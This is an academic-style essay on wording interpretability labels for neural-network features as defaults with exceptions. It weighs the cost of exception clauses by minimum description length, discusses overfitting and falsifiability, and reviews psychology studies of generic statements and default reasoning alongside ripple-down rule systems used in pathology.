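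NeuronScope's instructions require every condition to begin with "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when", so a description cannot include a rule for when the neuron stays silent. An older method had described one neuron as responding to certain American university towns, such as Corvallis and Stillwater. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three conditions: the name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. If the conditions are alternatives, the third makes the first two redundant, and the whole description means "any place name". If the neuron is in fact silent on most places, adding another condition in this format cannot correct the error. Adding a rule could correct it in a format where narrower rules override broader ones.

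The structured components of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi would need such a priority rule too. Some other pipelines avoid exceptions by filtering out features that have them. The filter for *SAEVerbalizer* gives its top consistency score only if nearly all of a feature's examples share one property, with "no material counterexamples". A system built on features selected this way will have little training in describing exceptions.

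### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave judges the same content in three formats, as a definition, as a list of cases and as a default with exceptions. Researchers would need features whose exceptions they already know, such as the Gemma feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". They would write the three versions, check that they imply the same prediction for every test input, and ask the same judges to predict when the feature fires. The test would need many exceptional inputs as well as ordinary ones.

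If the judges can see the whole input, any difference in accuracy comes from how easy each version is to use. To test whether defaults help readers who lack information, the researchers would have to hide part of the input, for example by cutting a snippet so that it no longer shows whether "Washington" stands for a government. They would also have to control for length, since a list might do badly only because it is long. They would need about 200 independent judgments per version to reliably detect a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy.

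Language models could make these judgments cheaply, but people might give different results. In the work on semantic regexes, the model judge scored the notation lower than natural language on almost every measure, while human participants did at least as well with it on most features. The human study used a small, hand-picked set of features, so the results don't contradict each other. But a format that suits a model judge may not be the best for people, so an experiment on defaults would need both kinds of judge.

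## What exceptions cost

Every exception makes a description longer. An exception may also overfit, meaning that it fits only the examples that prompted it, and if it is worded loosely enough, no observation can count against it. Length and overfitting are measurable, and allowing only the listed exceptions removes most of the vagueness.

### Counting bits

The principle of minimum description length (MDL) gives a way to compare a short rule that makes mistakes with a longer rule that makes fewer. It adds the size of the rule to the size of the corrections needed to get from the rule's predictions to the data, and prefers the smallest total. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of neural networks. In simplified notation, with $M$ for the model's behaviour and $E$ for the explanation:

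$$L(M) = L(E) + L(M \mid E)$$

In the earlier scoring example, a feature fires on 980 of the 1,000 tokens that start with S. If the other 20 had nothing in common, the corrections would have to pick them out one by one. There are $\binom{1000}{20}$ ways to choose 20 tokens from 1,000, so this takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138 \text{ bits,}$$

or about 7 bits per exception. (Stating that there are 20 of them takes up to 10 bits more, which the figures below leave out.)

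But all 20 are the word "short", so the two words "except 'short'" can replace those corrections. Choosing a word from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, which has 50,257 entries, takes 15.6 bits, so the two words take 31 bits. A better code would use fewer bits for common words, but using the same number for every word is good enough here. The table also includes the false exception from the same example, "small", and a plain list of words, assuming the 1,000 tokens contain 200 different words.

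| Description | Bits for the description | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 47 | 138 | 185 |
| "Starts with S, except 'short'" | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| "Starts with S, except 'small'" | 78 | 238 | 316 |
| All 199 words that activate the feature | 3,108 | 0 | 3,108 |

If the exceptions have nothing in common, listing them in the description is no better or worse under minimum description length (MDL) than leaving them to the corrections, since both take 138 bits. A two-word clause takes 31 bits, so it shortens the total only if it replaces at least four corrections, because picking three tokens out of 1,000 takes 27 bits and picking four takes 35.

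More text favours exceptions, because the describer writes the clause only once, while the corrections keep growing. If a share $q$ of the matching tokens are exceptions, marking them takes on average

$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits per token, so a clause of $e$ bits pays for itself after $e/H(q)$ tokens. For a 31-bit clause, that is about 220 tokens if 2% are exceptions and about 2,700 if 0.1% are. Over a large enough collection, then, MDL would accept almost any real exception with a name, including thousands that nobody would read.

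Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a limit on error and looking for the simplest explanation within it, instead of minimising the sum. With a limit of 3%, "starts with S" is good enough, but a limit of 1% requires the exception.

### When a default is shorter

Whether a default with exceptions is shorter than a narrower rule depends mainly on whether the cases left after the exceptions have a name. "Weekdays" is shorter than "days of the week, except Saturday and Sunday", but English has no word for every day except Thursday.

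We can also work out when a default is shorter than a list. Suppose a class has $K$ members with one-word names, the name of the class takes $g$ words, and the feature is silent on $j$ of the members. Listing the members that activate it takes $K - j$ words. The default takes $g + 1 + j$ words, including one for "except". The default is therefore shorter if

$$j < \frac{K - g - 1}{2}.$$

For "days of the week", $K$ is 7 and $g$ is 4, so a default with just one exception is already as long as the list, at six words each. If each state's name counts as one word, the default for "US states" is shorter than the list with up to 23 exceptions. If the feature is silent on most states, the describer should reverse the default and write "normally silent on US states, except" followed by the few that activate it.

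Some real features have too many exceptions for any of these formats. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In a small SAE, the general feature for S missed 682 of the S words in the test set, and one other feature, which responds to "st" anywhere in a word, absorbed 306 of them. One clause about "st" would cover many of those misses. But in a sparse SAE with about 65,000 features, about 79 features absorbed some of each letter's words, and each typically accounted for only about 1% of the words the general feature missed. Describing each in two words would add 158 words to the description of one general feature. Even then, the description wouldn't cover many of the missed words, because in the wider, sparser SAEs all the absorbing features together accounted for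 only 50% to 71% of them.

### Changing the features instead

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, also use MDL, but to choose the features rather than to word their descriptions. They treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's internal states to someone else. If an average of $L_0$ features fire on each token, out of a dictionary of $D$, and each activation needs $B$ bits of precision, the message takes at most about

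$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. For one GPT-2 SAE, with $L_0 = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$ and $B = 7$, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the raw internal state takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison flatters the SAE, which recovers only 93% of the variance.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text, which amounts to a list of cases with no general rules. Ayonrinde and colleagues say it needs 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

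Their treatment of exceptions is clearest in an example about animals and birds. To keep few features active, a standard SAE may learn one feature for birds and another for "generic animals", which fires on animals except birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues would rather have an "animal" feature that fires on every animal, plus a "bird" feature that needs transmitting only when "animal" is active. Neither description then needs an exception. If animals have probability $p_A$ and birds $p_B$, the two designs cost

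$$H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A)$$

bits per input, and the second is always smaller.

There is always a saving, but it can be tiny. If 10% of inputs contain animals and 2% contain birds, the two encodings take 0.5436 and 0.5412 bits, a difference of less than half a percent. When $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both small, the difference is close to $1.44\,(p_A - p_B)\,p_B$, which is negligible. These bits measure only the activations and leave out the shorter description, which probably matters more to a reader.

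In another of their examples, features with exceptions can take fewer bits. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each appear in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use two features, one for each concept, or three features, for A without B, B without A, and both together. If A and B occur independently, two features take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95. If half of the inputs with A also contain B, two features still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.86. Three features are then the better choice under MDL, even though two of them need an "except" in their descriptions.

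Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without knowing what the others are doing. Some exceptions break this condition, such as one that names feature 1085 as the source of the S in "short", because the reader then has to know what feature 1085 is doing. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, and nobody could keep track of more than a few of them. An exception that names only the word "short" meets the condition.

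Gauderis and colleagues likewise prefer to restructure a model into simpler parts, but they add a condition called the parsimony criterion. A more compact decomposition gives a shorter explanation only if it shortens the description of the parts by at least as much as it lengthens the description of how those parts relate to human concepts. An SAE with absorption could fail this test because some of its features need long lists of exceptions, even though fewer features are active. Nobody can yet calculate whether it does, because the length of the second description depends on the reader.

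Restructuring is better when the exception is an artefact of the SAE and someone can train another one. An auditor still needs the longer description if they have to work with an existing dictionary, or if the model itself computes the exception.

### Exceptions fitted to the examples

A description can reach perfect accuracy on any set of examples by listing every failure as an exception. Under minimum description length (MDL), this is no improvement, because the list takes as many bits as the corrections it replaces. Exceptions that name a category are harder to judge, because there are so many categories to try that one may fit the failures by chance.

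The more conditions a describer tries, the greater the risk of finding a false exception by chance. If a feature is silent at random on 20% of matching inputs, and the describer tries 50,000 conditions that each cover three examples, the expected number of conditions that cover only silent examples is about $50{,}000 \times 0.2^3 = 400$. With nine examples per condition, the expected number falls to 0.03. If the feature is silent on only 2% of matching inputs, four examples per condition reduce it to 0.008. The number of examples needed to support an exception therefore depends on how common unexplained gaps are, and a describer who doesn't know how common they are should test the exception on new inputs.

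Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on descriptions of SAE features, though not specifically on exceptions. Their inputs were 168,964 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary, each made only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They set aside 20% for testing. For each feature, they showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a sample of 30 tokens on which the feature fires and 30 on which it doesn't, matched for length, frequency and whether they are English words. They asked the model to write a rule of at most 20 words or answer that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and had it pick out the unseen tokens that satisfied it.

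A rule passed if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Of 150 features chosen at random, 79% received a rule but only 26% received one that passed, so about a third of the rules passed.

This shows how often a plausible description fails on new data, but overfitting is only one possible cause. Some features may have no pattern that can be described in 20 words. The tokens also appeared in a fixed prompt, which hides features that depend on ordinary context. Zhang and colleagues also say the model over-generalised from the most salient tokens. An exception might repair a rule that is too general, so the result is a reason to test exceptions rather than avoid them.

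Another of their experiments comes closer to the form "A, except B". They took 120 pairs of features that often fire together and had the model write rules, from examples, for the tokens on which one fires but the other doesn't. On average, these rules did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and they matched tokens on which both fire more often than the tokens they were supposed to describe. Rules written for the shared tokens worked well for 31% of the pairs. So the part of a feature that doesn't overlap with another often has no simple description, which counts against looking for a narrower rule in such cases. But the experiment didn't test "A, except B" rules built from good descriptions of A and B.

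Passing on unseen data isn't always enough either. The rule for the feature that best covers words starting with B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' true proportions, which favoured broad rules. This is another reason to weight test inputs by how common they are.

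A description can be long without being overfitted. Friedman and colleagues found that for a majority of the attention features in GPT-2 small, around 100 skip-gram rules joined by "or" describe the feature well. Each rule names two input features out of 24,576, which takes about 29 bits, so 100 rules take about 2,900 bits, the same as 187 words at the flat rate above. Twenty exceptions of two words each would take 40 words. For these features, listing what activates them may take far more words than listing what suppresses them.

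Friedman and colleagues tested the rules for each feature on text beginnings that they had held back. Of the 200 they collected per feature, half were those with the highest activations and half were random ones that did not activate it. Recording which of the 200 activate the feature would take at most 200 bits, so 2,900 bits of rules are worthwhile only if they also work on much more text. There is some reason to expect this, because one version of the method ranks rules by the model's weights without looking at any examples, which makes a lucky fit unlikely. But the test was fairly easy, since it left out weak activations and texts that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature.

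### "Unless something intervenes"

The description "fires on capital-city names, unless something intervenes" is compatible with every possible observation, because any failure to fire can be attributed to something intervening. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that any explanation of a neural network must be falsifiable before it is worth comparing with others. Their example of an unfalsifiable explanation is the theory that the seasons change whenever Zeus wants them to.

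Philosophers have long made a similar objection to laws that hold only "other things being equal", such as the law that raising a price lowers demand. The list of other things never ends, so any version of the law that spells out only some of them is probably false. But if we leave them unspecified, the law seems compatible with any result, because we can count every failure as an exception.

A feature description can avoid this dilemma by listing its exceptions and stating that there are no others. "Fires on capital-city names, except where the name stands for a government outside a headline, with no other exceptions" would be false if the feature did not fire on "Washington won in overtime", just as the crisp definition would be. Most describers would want a less strict claim, so they can replace "no other exceptions" with a rate, such as "fires on at least 98% of the rest". If the feature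 then failed to fire on 12 of 200 randomly sampled names outside the listed exception, that would be strong evidence against the description, because a feature with a true rate of 98% would fail that often in less than 0.1% of such samples.

The obvious worry is that the describer will reopen the list after every failure. Each version would be testable, but the series of versions would not be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's answer is that a good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit increases

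$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity},$$

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Measured in bits, this is the total description length with the sign reversed. By this standard, adding "except 'short'" to "starts with S" is a real improvement, since the total falls from 185 bits to 78. Adding 20 unrelated exceptions gains nothing. However, the formula uses only data that the describer has already seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on new data as a separate virtue, and it is the one that stops a describer from patching a description forever, as long as each new version has to face fresh inputs.

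They also adapt a measure of how ad hoc an added hypothesis is. For an exception $X$, an original description $D$ and background knowledge $K$, it is

$$P(X) - P(X \mid D, K),$$

so an exception is less ad hoc if there was already some reason to expect it. The exception for "short" does well here, because absorption is common and another feature carries the S direction on that word. It also suggests a further test, which is whether the general feature stays silent on variants such as "SHORT". In practice, nobody has the probabilities needed to calculate the measure. But a describer can still ask whether anything supports an exception apart from the failure that prompted it.

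### Which exceptions to keep

The first check is whether the exception holds on inputs that were not used to find it. Let $s$ be the share of exceptional inputs on which the feature is inactive. If the feature is inactive on all 20 inputs tested, setting $s$ to 0.86, the lower limit at 95% confidence, is safer than setting it to 1.

Next comes how often the exception applies and how much is at stake. Let $n$ be the number of exceptional inputs a reader can expect to meet. Without the clause, the reader expects the feature to fire and is wrong on a share $s$ of them, at a cost of $c$ each. With the clause, the reader expects silence and is wrong on the rest, at a cost of $c'$ each. If reading the clause costs $r$, it is worth keeping when

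$$n\,\bigl[s\,c - (1-s)\,c'\bigr] > r.$$

Suppose someone uses the S feature to examine ten words, each with a 2% chance of being "short", so $n$ is 0.2. If either kind of mistake wastes ten seconds, the clause saves about 1.4 seconds, so it isn't worth including if it takes two seconds to read. Now suppose the feature is an alarm for harmful text, its exception is just as rare, and relying on the alarm when it doesn't go off leads to an hour of repair work. The same clause would then save about ten minutes. MDL alone would treat the two exceptions alike because it ignores the consequences of mistakes.

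The description should still give an overall rate for gaps that aren't worth a separate clause, such as "inactive on about 2% of other matches, for unknown reasons". This adds only a few words, and readers can test the rate on a new sample.

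## Experiments on how people read rules with exceptions

Whether an exception is worth the extra words also depends on how readers use it. Psychologists have tested how people interpret, apply and learn rules with exceptions, but their experiments used invented animals, household objects and coloured shapes rather than features of neural networks. People use such rules easily, but they guess how many exceptions there are, and they let a known exception influence their judgements about cases it doesn't cover.

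### What readers infer from a bare default

"Lorches have purple feathers" is a generic statement, one that generalises about a category without a word such as "all" or "most". A label such as "fires on capital-city names" works the same way. Readers can't tell from a generic statement alone how common the exceptions are, because the rate varies widely. According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, "ants are insects" has no exceptions, "ducks lay eggs" has about 50%, and "sharks attack people" has as many as 99%.

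Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) measured these guesses with made-up animals. One group read statements like the one about lorches and estimated what percentage of the animals had the property. Another group was told the percentage, from 10% to 90%, and judged whether the generic was true. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which the second group accepted a generic averaged about 70%, as Cella, Marchak and colleagues report in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (2022). Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and again found a large gap. Across four preregistered studies with 665 participants, the gap was about as large for statements about groups of people as for statements about animals. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) found the gap in children too.

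Adding "usually" to a label lowers the percentage readers infer from it, but they still tend to infer a higher percentage than they would require for the label to be true. The 2010 study found no such gap for statements with "most", but Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that its scoring hid the gap. Someone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" would accept the statement at 70% and 90% and be scored at the average, 80%, although their real minimum is just above 50%. Reuter and colleagues instead asked one group for the minimum percentage that would make a statement true, and another group for the percentage they would infer from it. With 114 participants, the inferred percentage was about ten points higher than the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". For plain generics, the gap was not significant in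 that study, but it was in a second one with 104 participants and dangerous properties. In both studies, people gave lower percentages for "usually" than for plain generics.

Reuter and colleagues point out that this gap need not mislead anyone if speakers use a generalisation only when the true rate is close to what listeners will infer. Feature descriptions have not met that standard. Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64, so a reader who assumed 95% would expect a neuron to be silent on 5 of 100 matching inputs, when it is actually silent on 36. Experienced researchers may assume a lower rate, because people adjust their guesses to what they know about a subject, but the experiments did not test them.

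Giving the rate may not fully solve the problem. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, found that people's estimates of how common a property is do not fully explain their predictions about a particular member of the category. Accepting the generic statement also made people more likely to assume that the member had the property. A reader who accepts "fires on capital-city names" might therefore trust it in a single case more than a rate of 88% justifies.

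People who label features must decide whether the evidence is good enough for a label, and they may be swayed by more than how common the pattern is. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) reports that people accepted generics more often when the property was more common, but also when it distinguished the category from one they had met earlier. Someone who has just labelled a similar feature could therefore accept a label mainly because it tells the two apart. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes the theory that people also accept generics about harmful things more readily, because failing to avoid a harmful thing is worse than avoiding a harmless one. Cimpian and colleagues found such an effect but Reuter and colleagues did not, so it is unclear whether labels like "fires on threats" need extra scrutiny.

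### Mentioning an exception makes people cautious

Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, told people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Virtually everyone agreed that she would study late in the library. When Byrne added the premise "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% accepted that conclusion, according to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. Byrne and colleagues (1999), in *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, ran four more experiments on this suppression effect. In one example, Lisa goes to a play if she meets her friend, with the added condition "if she had enough money".

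In classical logic, adding a premise can't invalidate a conclusion, so people seem to treat the first rule as a default. But they are more cautious than default logic requires. Nobody told them that the library was closed, and a default that applies unless the library is known to be closed would still support the conclusion that she studies late.

A label with an exception could make readers similarly cautious. Suppose a feature is labelled "normally fires on capital-city names, but not where the name stands for a government", and a snippet is too short to show what "Washington" means. In default logic, the reader should conclude that the feature fires, which is right for 88 of the 100 names in the invented collection. A reader who reacts like most of Byrne's participants would not conclude this. To use the label well, they need to know how rare the exception is, or what to assume when they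 can't tell whether it applies.

People told only that "if she has an essay to write, she will study late" may wrongly conclude that she won't study late without an essay. Rumain, Connell and Braine (1983) found that people make this mistake less often when they learn of another condition with the same result, such as having a textbook to read. Similarly, an "or" clause in a feature description discourages readers from assuming that the feature is inactive everywhere outside the first rule, while an exception makes them less sure that the rule holds in the cases it covers.

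### People and the benchmark problems

In 1989, Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for nonmonotonic logics, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. One of them concerns two heavy blocks, A and B. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but A is not. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because an exception for A has no bearing on B.

Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave 80 psychology students four problems about rules with exceptions, rewritten as everyday stories. In one story, electric drills are normally in a cabinet, but one of two drills is on the workbench. The students wrote their own answers and could answer "can't tell". 58.5% of answers matched the benchmark, which applies the rule to the second object, 10% treated the second object like the exception, and 17.6% were "can't tell".

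The answers depended on details that make no difference in the logics. In some versions, the students knew only that the first object was not in its usual place, while in others they knew where it was. Some versions also listed things the two objects had in common. In *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, Elio and Pelletier (1996) then varied the kind of similarity and collected multiple-choice answers from 69 students. One story was about two medical journals, one of which the university keeps in a reading room instead of the library. Depending on the version, the journals shared nothing in particular, superficial properties such as light-blue covers, or properties that could explain the exception, such as being expensive and often stolen.

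| Year | What the students knew | Applied the default | Treated it like the exception | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Location unknown, few similarities | 76% | 5% | 14% |
| 1993 | Location known, few similarities | 61% | 9% | 22% |
| 1993 | Location unknown, many similarities | 53% | 6% | 19% |
| 1993 | Location known, many similarities | 45% | 20% | 17% |
| 1996 | No similarities | 70% | 12% | 7% |
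| 1996 | Superficial similarities | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| 1996 | Similarities that could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 21% |

The 1996 result is weaker than it looks, because the data did not deviate significantly from a statistical model with no effect of similarity (p = 0.068). But the two studies found effects in the same direction, and the students' habit is sensible. If a feature doesn't fire on "Washington said" because the name stands for a government, it probably doesn't fire on "London said" either. A describer who writes only "except 'Washington said'" leaves the reader to work out how far the exception extends, so it helps to give the reason. If the exception applies to only one word, as with "short", the describer can instead name a similar word on which the feature does fire, such as "small".

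Students were also less willing to apply a default to an object that was an exception to another default. In one problem, heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red, but heavy block B is not red. When students answered for themselves, 44% concluded that B was on the table, compared with 60% to 63% on the other three problems. Elio and Pelletier thought that no theory at the time allowed for this, but rational closure gives a similar result because of the drowning problem.

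The effect of the number of known exceptions is less clear. In a pilot study, students learned that animals normally don't fly, that birds normally do, and that ostriches don't. About 90% concluded that other birds fly. When the problem also mentioned that bats fly, only 53% concluded this, although bats are irrelevant to whether other birds fly. In 1996, Elio and Pelletier gave 64 students problems with the same structure about trees, snakes, cigarette taxes and medieval instruments. The extra exception hardly changed answers to the question equivalent to whether other birds fly. On the question equivalent to whether other animals fly, it reduced the share who applied the general rule from 71% to 58% for natural kinds, but that share rose slightly for artificial categories.

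In another result from 1996, the share of students who gave the accepted answer about "other birds" fell from 69% to between 41% and 47% when problems about artificial categories included the sizes of the classes. Elio and Pelletier suggest that the numbers made students think about how much such categories vary. These numbers were not exception rates, but giving readers an exception rate may also do more than correct their estimate.

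For conflicts like the Nixon diamond, the accepted answer is that no conclusion follows. In the pilot study, half of the students drew a conclusion anyway, and they split evenly between "hawk" and "pacifist". If a label has rules for both medical text and code but doesn't cover medical software, its readers may likewise make opposite predictions, with no sign that a rule is missing.

Language models can misread defaults too. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested either confused default inferences with strict deductions or treated generics as universal statements. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among those that had scored above 75% without examples. Today's best models may do much better, but a cheap or older model should be tested on a few defaults before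 it is used as a judge.

### Learning and remembering exceptions

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) studied how people learn categories by trial and error. They used eight objects that differed in three ways, such as colour, shape and size, and divided them into two groups of four. There are six basic types of division. In Type I, one property determines an object's group. For example, all black objects belong to group A. In Type VI, all three properties matter and no simple rule works, so people more or less have to memorise all eight objects.

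Type V is a rule with exceptions. For example, black objects belong to group A and white objects to group B, except that the small black square belongs to B and the small white square to A. The rule is right for six of the eight objects. People found Type V harder to learn than Type I but easier than Type VI, so the imperfect rule helped them. However, they found Type II, in which the answer depends on a combination of two properties, easier than Type V. A precise definition can therefore be easier to learn than a default, even when the definition has two conditions.

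Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed a rule-plus-exception model of how people learn such categories, in which a learner first looks for a simple rule that works perfectly. If there isn't one, the learner adopts a rule that works well enough and stores exceptions to it, often remembering only some of their properties. Someone who stores "small" instead of "small square" will then apply the exception too widely. The model reproduces many results on category learning, but so do models in which people store only individual examples, so the data don't prove that people think in defaults.

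Palmeri and Nosofsky (1995) found that people later recognised exceptions better than objects that followed the rule. Sakamoto and Love (2004) found that this advantage was greater for exceptions to a stronger pattern. But these participants had seen each exception many times and had to classify it correctly, so the results may not apply to someone who reads a label once. Leslie and Gelman (2012) found that children and adults tend to remember statements with quantifiers such as "most" as generics, without the quantifier. A reader could therefore remember a striking exception but forget the word "usually". Auditors should have the full label in front of them whenever they use it.

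### How much effort an exception takes to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much effort different kinds of complexity require. They recruited 900 people online but analysed data from only 367, mostly because many of the others had failed practice questions. Participants used lists of rules to predict which foods or medicines would suit invented aliens, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

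Each extra line added about one second to the response time, so going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds. Each new concept added about six seconds, so going from one to five added over 20. The evidence for the effect of lines is less consistent. Lage and colleagues write that this effect was significant only for foods, but their p-values are much lower for medicines. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

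Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they defined it separately and then used its name. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this work, found the same pattern. This is a reason to write "where the name stands for a government" in a feature label rather than use a technical term such as "metonymic use" and define it separately.

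None of these complications significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations slowed participants down instead of causing mistakes. An auditor in a hurry might make those mistakes. Participants were slower and less accurate when asked about changing one fact than when asked for a prediction. An auditor considers a similar change when asking whether a feature would still fire if one word were different.

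A describer can weigh these reading times when deciding whether to keep an exception. If an auditor rereads the label for every matching input and 2% of those inputs are exceptions, a one-second clause saves time only if each mistake it prevents would waste more than 50 seconds. For a six-second clause with a new concept, the threshold is five minutes.

Lage and colleagues used lists of cases, with no exceptions overriding a default. Evidence on rules that do override one another is less favourable to defaults. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in which people were faster and more accurate with separate rules than with an ordered list, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. A default with nested exceptions requires a similar check, because the reader has to make sure no narrower rule applies, but it usually has fewer rules to check than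 a long list.

### What a label should tell its readers

These experiments moderately support using labels with a default and a few exceptions. People understand such rules without training and withdraw conclusions when they should. But their reasoning doesn't follow any one logic, so the writer of a label can't rely on readers to know how common exceptions are, extend an exception correctly or notice an unresolved conflict. Deeply nested exceptions are probably best avoided.

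If the invented collection consists of news stories, a label for the capital-city feature could read:

> The feature fires on 88% of capital-city names in news stories. It does not fire on the other 12%, which appear outside headlines and stand for a government, as in "Washington said". When it is unclear what a name stands for, the default is to expect the feature to fire. The feature has not been tested on names of sports teams.

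The first sentence replaces the reader's guess of about 95% with the measured rate and names the kind of text that rate applies to. The second gives the exception as a single condition instead of an exception to an exception, and shows what it has in common with similar cases, such as "London said". The third is for readers who would otherwise refuse to predict anything once they know an exception exists. It would be bad advice for the diplomatic reports, where most names stand for governments, so the describer would have to change it along with the rate. The last sentence marks a case that readers would otherwise guess at.

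This label has 43 words, compared with 25 for the original default, and most users don't need all of it at once. An interface could show the first two sentences and keep the rest one click away, as long as the rate stays next to the rule.

Researchers could test such labels cheaply by adapting the task that Cimpian and colleagues used. They would choose features with known precision and show each participant a bare label, the same label with "usually", or a label that gives the rate and the main exception. Participants would first estimate how often the feature fires on matching text, then predict whether it fires on each of several snippets, including exceptions, cases that resemble the exceptions, and snippets too short to tell. Unlike the user study of semantic regexes, this would show whether readers apply an exception too widely.

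## Tools for defaults and the reliability of human audits

If readers forget exceptions or can't tell which rule takes priority, a program could store the rules for every feature, apply the right one to each input and warn the auditor when no rule settles a case. There appears to be no published study of people auditing a model with such a tool, so the evidence on whether it would help is indirect.

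The nearest existing tool is probably NeSyFOLD, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. It works on image classifiers whose filters each detect a local visual pattern. NeSyFOLD runs the classifier on its training images, records how the last layer of filters responds, and derives rules with defaults and exceptions. Another algorithm then gives the filters readable labels. An invented example of such a rule is "the picture shows a bathroom if the tile filter is active, unless the oven filter is active too". These rules describe what follows from a filter's activity, whereas a feature description specifies when the feature fires. The rules also become much harder to understand as they gain conditions.

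Audits of model internals are the most similar to the missing study, although the auditors had ordinary descriptions without rules for exceptions. Experiments in which people learn or read about an AI's mistakes are less similar. The work of pathologists and tax lawyers is the least similar, because their rules describe medicine and law rather than a model, but they have used defaults for real work.

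### Correcting a rule by adding an exception

In ripple-down rules, which Paul Compton and Bob Jansen described in 1990, a system starts with a single default, and an expert corrects each wrong answer by attaching an exception to the rule that produced it. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) gives a rescue example in which the default is to do nothing. That is wrong if someone is buried, so the expert adds an exception for digging that person out.

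Someone could build the invented capital-city description in the same way. Suppose that the feature turns out to be silent on names of sports teams, and that the describer sees these four inputs in order:

| Input | Prediction | Feature | Rule the describer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is crowded in July" | silent (rule 0) | fires | 1, exception to 0: fires on capital-city names |
| "Washington said on Tuesday" | fires (rule 1) | silent | 2, exception to 1: silent if the name stands for a government |
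| "Washington warns Tehran" | silent (rule 2) | fires | 3, exception to 2: fires in headlines |
| "Washington won in overtime" | fires (rule 1) | silent | 4, exception to 1: silent if the name stands for a team |

To make a prediction, the program starts at rule 0, "always silent". Whenever a rule's condition holds, the program tries that rule's exceptions in the order the describer added them. It then predicts the conclusion of the last rule that held.

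When a rule gives the wrong answer for a new input, the describer compares that input with the one that prompted the rule and picks a difference between them. The name stands for a government in "Washington said on Tuesday" but not in "Paris is crowded in July", so this difference becomes the condition of rule 2. The program puts the new rule in the right place, and nobody has to edit rule 1.

The describer could also pick the wrong difference, such as that "Washington" begins with W. The new rule would still be correct on both inputs, but it would wrongly predict that the feature is inactive on "Warsaw is crowded in July". A pathologist might not discover a mistake like this until a patient's case exposed it, but someone describing a feature can check immediately by running the model on other capitals that begin with W.

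Ripple-down rules always give exactly one answer, but the answer can depend on the order in which the rules were added. Suppose a describer adds "fires on medical text", with the exception "silent on code", and then adds "fires on German text". Given a drug-dosing program with German comments, the system reaches the medical rule first, applies its exception and predicts silence. If the describer had added the German rule first, the same rules would predict that the feature fires. Madzime and Meyer's closure check would flag this overlap, whereas a ripple-down system resolves it without reporting it.

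Pathology laboratories have used these rules to write comments on test results for the doctors who ordered them. In an early hospital system called PEIRS, a staff pathologist maintained the rules as part of routine duties and didn't need programming skills. The system gained over 950 rules in its first nine months, covering thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests. That is about five rules per working day, so a typical rule can't have taken very long to add.

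Later systems were much larger. Beamtree (2023), the company that makes RippleDown, cites a study in which 185 sets of rules in 12 laboratories processed over 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The software released 85.4% of the reports automatically. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a system that released wrong comments could have the same rate. Both records support the claim that experts can maintain a large set of defaults by adding exceptions, without help from programmers. Neither includes a count of unnoticed errors or a comparison with another format.

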